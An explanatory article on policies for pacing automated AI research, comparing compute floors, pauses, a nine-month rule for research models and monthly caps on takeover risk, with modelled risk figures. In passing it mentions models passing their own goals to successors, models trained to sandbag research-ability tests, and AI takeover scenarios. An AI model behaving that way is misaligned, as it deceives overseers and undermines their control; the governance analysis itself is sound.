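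A limit on the pace of AI progress is hard to enforce because progress is hard to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the earlier pace, but 1.3 or 3 times was also quite possible. With evidence like that, a regulator enforcing a limit of twice today's pace could not tell whether Anthropic was well within it or far beyond it. The limit would work better against a tenfold acceleration, which would be much easier to recognise.

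### The if-then plan

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) would leave most research alone until it crossed a dangerous threshold. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could use those resources to serve customers and build new applications, or to make models safer and help society withstand attacks.

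One attraction of a threshold rule is that people who disagree about the danger could all accept it. Someone who doubts that AI can automate research would expect companies never to reach the threshold, and so would have little reason to object. Fist and colleagues also want early measures to be worth having even if the danger never appears. For instance, they recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff in the leading companies.

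The plan is unfinished, because nobody has set the thresholds. Fist and colleagues leave open which activities the rules should cover, where the resources should go and how long policymakers would have to decide. They would rely on companies to volunteer most technical information about how automated their research is, and would reserve legal requirements for risk management, incidents and similar matters. Chan and colleagues are more willing to require that technical information by law. Government staff inside the companies could partly make up for missing reports, but only if they had wide access.

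Even a complete version of the plan might let the other governance targets shift quickly. Fist and colleagues want to keep jumps like the one Claude Mythos made in hacking from happening every day, but they accept that AI might still improve much faster than it does now. A compute threshold could therefore go out of date several times faster than it does today, even if every company obeyed the plan.

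### Making the pace itself the target

A deliberate slowdown would limit the speed of research directly. If a law kept research from accelerating, the other governance targets would keep changing at roughly their present speed. In the earlier example of a capability that soon needs fewer operations than the EU's threshold, regulators would have 15 months to adjust instead of five.

Companies would continue to buy chips during a slowdown. The rule would have to take effect early, since it could not recall published models or undo discoveries.

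The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four such rules for American companies and calls them tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run those models, and companies might stockpile training data for later. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap that the government could order at short notice while it prepared something better.

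### Reserving compute for customers and safety

Research to improve AI models could resume if companies had to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for other uses. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% to improve its models. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check the figures.

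Publication is meant to address the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. A company that used the 25% to make its models stronger would pay for all the chips and then have to share the results with its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might avoid testing safety methods on its real models, because the code would reveal how it built them. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5%, allow some exceptions and raise the floor if the arrangement worked.

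The floors would slow research less over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan assumes that a company normally uses half its compute for capability research and that quadrupling this compute doubles the speed of research. Cutting the share from 50% to 5% would then slow research to about a third of its speed. But if the company's total compute doubled every six months, as Gan also assumes, 5% of the total after about 20 months would be as much compute as the original 50%. Better AI researchers would also get more out of each chip. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the government test companies' internal models and adjust the floors.

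### Using only older models for research

Another rule would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model could not immediately help build its successor, so each round of the software feedback loop would take at least nine months. Under Toby Ord's result about minimum round lengths, AI could still improve quickly, but the rounds could not keep getting shorter and lead to runaway progress.

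This rule becomes stricter as research accelerates. If progress reached ten times today's pace, a nine-month-old model would be behind the newest one by the equivalent of seven and a half years of progress at today's pace, and would be a much worse researcher. The AI Futures Project says the rule would allow faster progress than the compute floors at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where it expects the danger to be greater. The public might also get a model before the company could use it for research, the reverse of the usual order.

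Auditors would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research, which is not always clear. A model that fixes a bug in a company's billing system is not doing AI research, but one that fixes a bug in its general data-processing software might be. Companies could also improve the software around an old model or give it more inference compute without training a new one. Once a model as good as an expert had passed the nine-month mark, a company could run millions of copies of it.

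### Capping the risk

The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule, if governments could make it work, would directly limit the risk each company creates. Several outside groups would study each company from the inside and estimate the chance that its upcoming work would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month. A company could then go faster by making its work safer, for example by choosing a less efficient model design that is easier to monitor. If it caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, withdrawing the model would lower the company's risk score but would not help it meet a compute floor.

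The worked case starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI dominates top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the risk cap, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project converts that 40% to an average of roughly 1% per company per month for three companies.

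The total risk depends on how long the period lasts. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined risk would be about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30 months. A slowdown that added a year would therefore need a lower monthly cap to keep the total the same. Gan similarly finds that a slightly higher cap would guarantee only that the total stayed below 77%, though the simulated risk is much lower because companies would not reach the cap every month.

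All these percentages are judgements. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and chose its numbers as examples. Gan cites a much lower estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If experts disagree this much, a company's score might depend mainly on which assessors the government picked. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that METR's existing report on the risks at AI companies doesn't include the numerical estimates the cap would need.

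### Whether a risk cap can meet a deadline

A government that feared a foreign rival would want to limit both delay and danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works out when a government could promise both. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months at full speed, a 75% risk and a year of permissible delay. Safety research reduces the danger of every later model, but nobody knows by how much.

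Gan separates the danger of running a model, which builds up with time, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. Without any safety research, running the final model would cause a catastrophe after about eleven days on average. That is about 57 times the danger the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the cap would take about 17 months.

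The company has 30 months, the 18 it needs at full speed plus the 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, and no rule could keep both promises. The true minimum is higher, because the company also has to develop the model.

Gan then describes a schedule that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year entirely on safety. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development schedule with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50% and keep using the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. Customers get no service for 30 months, but Gan estimates that this loses only 13% of the value of five years' service, because so much of that value comes later. If safety research is as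 productive as assumed, a version that begins with seven and a half months of safety work loses about 4%.

Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because companies spend longer running dangerous models. Floors strict enough to use up the whole year of delay would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that companies must use older models would raise it by 16.8 points. A risk cap, by contrast, limits the danger and lets the delay grow, so if safety research is half as productive as assumed, development is delayed by 25 months instead of 12.

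These results cannot confirm the AI Futures Project's judgements, because Gan used those judgements to calculate how productive safety research is. But they show why timing matters if research accelerates. In the scenario, AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three of the 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those three months. The risk passes the monthly cap after about 13 months. A regulator who waited for a yearly report might learn of this only after development had finished.

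| Rule | What it measures | Who measures it | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Revenue and training compute | The company and a yearly auditor | Each audit covers ten years' worth of progress |
| Duties based on research spending | Yearly spending on research or compute | The company's accountants | Still finds the leaders, but yearly accounts arrive late |
| Research reports and auditors inside companies | Automation and the speed of progress | The company and resident auditors | Auditors may notice within days, but need power to act |
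| If-then plan | Dangerous kinds of research | CAISI and the companies | Works only if experts have already set thresholds |
| Temporary pause | Compute not serving customers | Auditors and whistleblowers | Stops new training, but has to start early |
| Floors of 70% and 25% | Shares of compute | Resident auditors | Slows research less as chips and AI improve |
| Models at least nine months old | Age of the AI doing research | Resident auditors | Becomes stricter automatically |
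| Monthly risk cap | Forecast chance of catastrophe | Several outside assessors | Each monthly forecast covers ten months' worth of progress |
| Risk cap with a deadline | Danger and delay | Outside assessors | Most safety work has to come before the fast phase |

### Objections to slowing research

The most common objection to slowing down is that foreign rivals would keep going. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from them. It suggests the United States could slow down for part of that year and speed up again if China came close. American companies' security is also too weak to keep out a determined government, so racing ahead might give China the strongest models soon after American companies built them.

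This reply depends on China continuing to rely on American models. If Chinese companies automated their own research and reached ten times today's pace, they would make four to eight months of progress in 12 to 24 days. American officials might not have time to notice, let alone lift the restrictions. An international agreement could last longer, but it would take longer to negotiate and need stricter verification.

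Governments could also abuse the rules. Compute floors treat every company alike, so a government would find it hard to use them to punish a particular one. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could check the company's records against the rule. A risk score depends on judgement, so it would be hard to prove that an assessor had been unfair. Risk scores are therefore the easiest rule to misuse, though they come closest to measuring danger. Fist and colleagues say governments should avoid creating any regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance by favouring a small group of companies.

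Companies would look for ways around the measurements. They might train a model to do badly on tests of research ability, so the AI Futures Project suggests that testers briefly train it on research tasks to bring out what it can do. A company could also sell AI services to a partner, which would count as serving customers, and then buy back training data the partner had produced with them. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Auditors would have to check compliance with each new ban.

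The last drawback is that some benefits would arrive later, such as the faster economic growth and new cures for diseases that Fist and colleagues mention. Under the 70% floor, customers would probably get more computing power than they do now, so existing AI could spread faster, but better models would come later. Unused research capacity could also build up. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement collapsed, companies could put all the chips they had accumulated back into research and advance very fast.

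### What companies and governments have adopted

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Fist and colleagues point out that the letter does not justify its claims in detail and that many policies would satisfy its request.

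Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). But METR's work at Anthropic showed that a company may still decide how much of the evaluators' evidence the public sees.

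On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Illinois's audit requirement is binding, but its first audits are not due until 2028.
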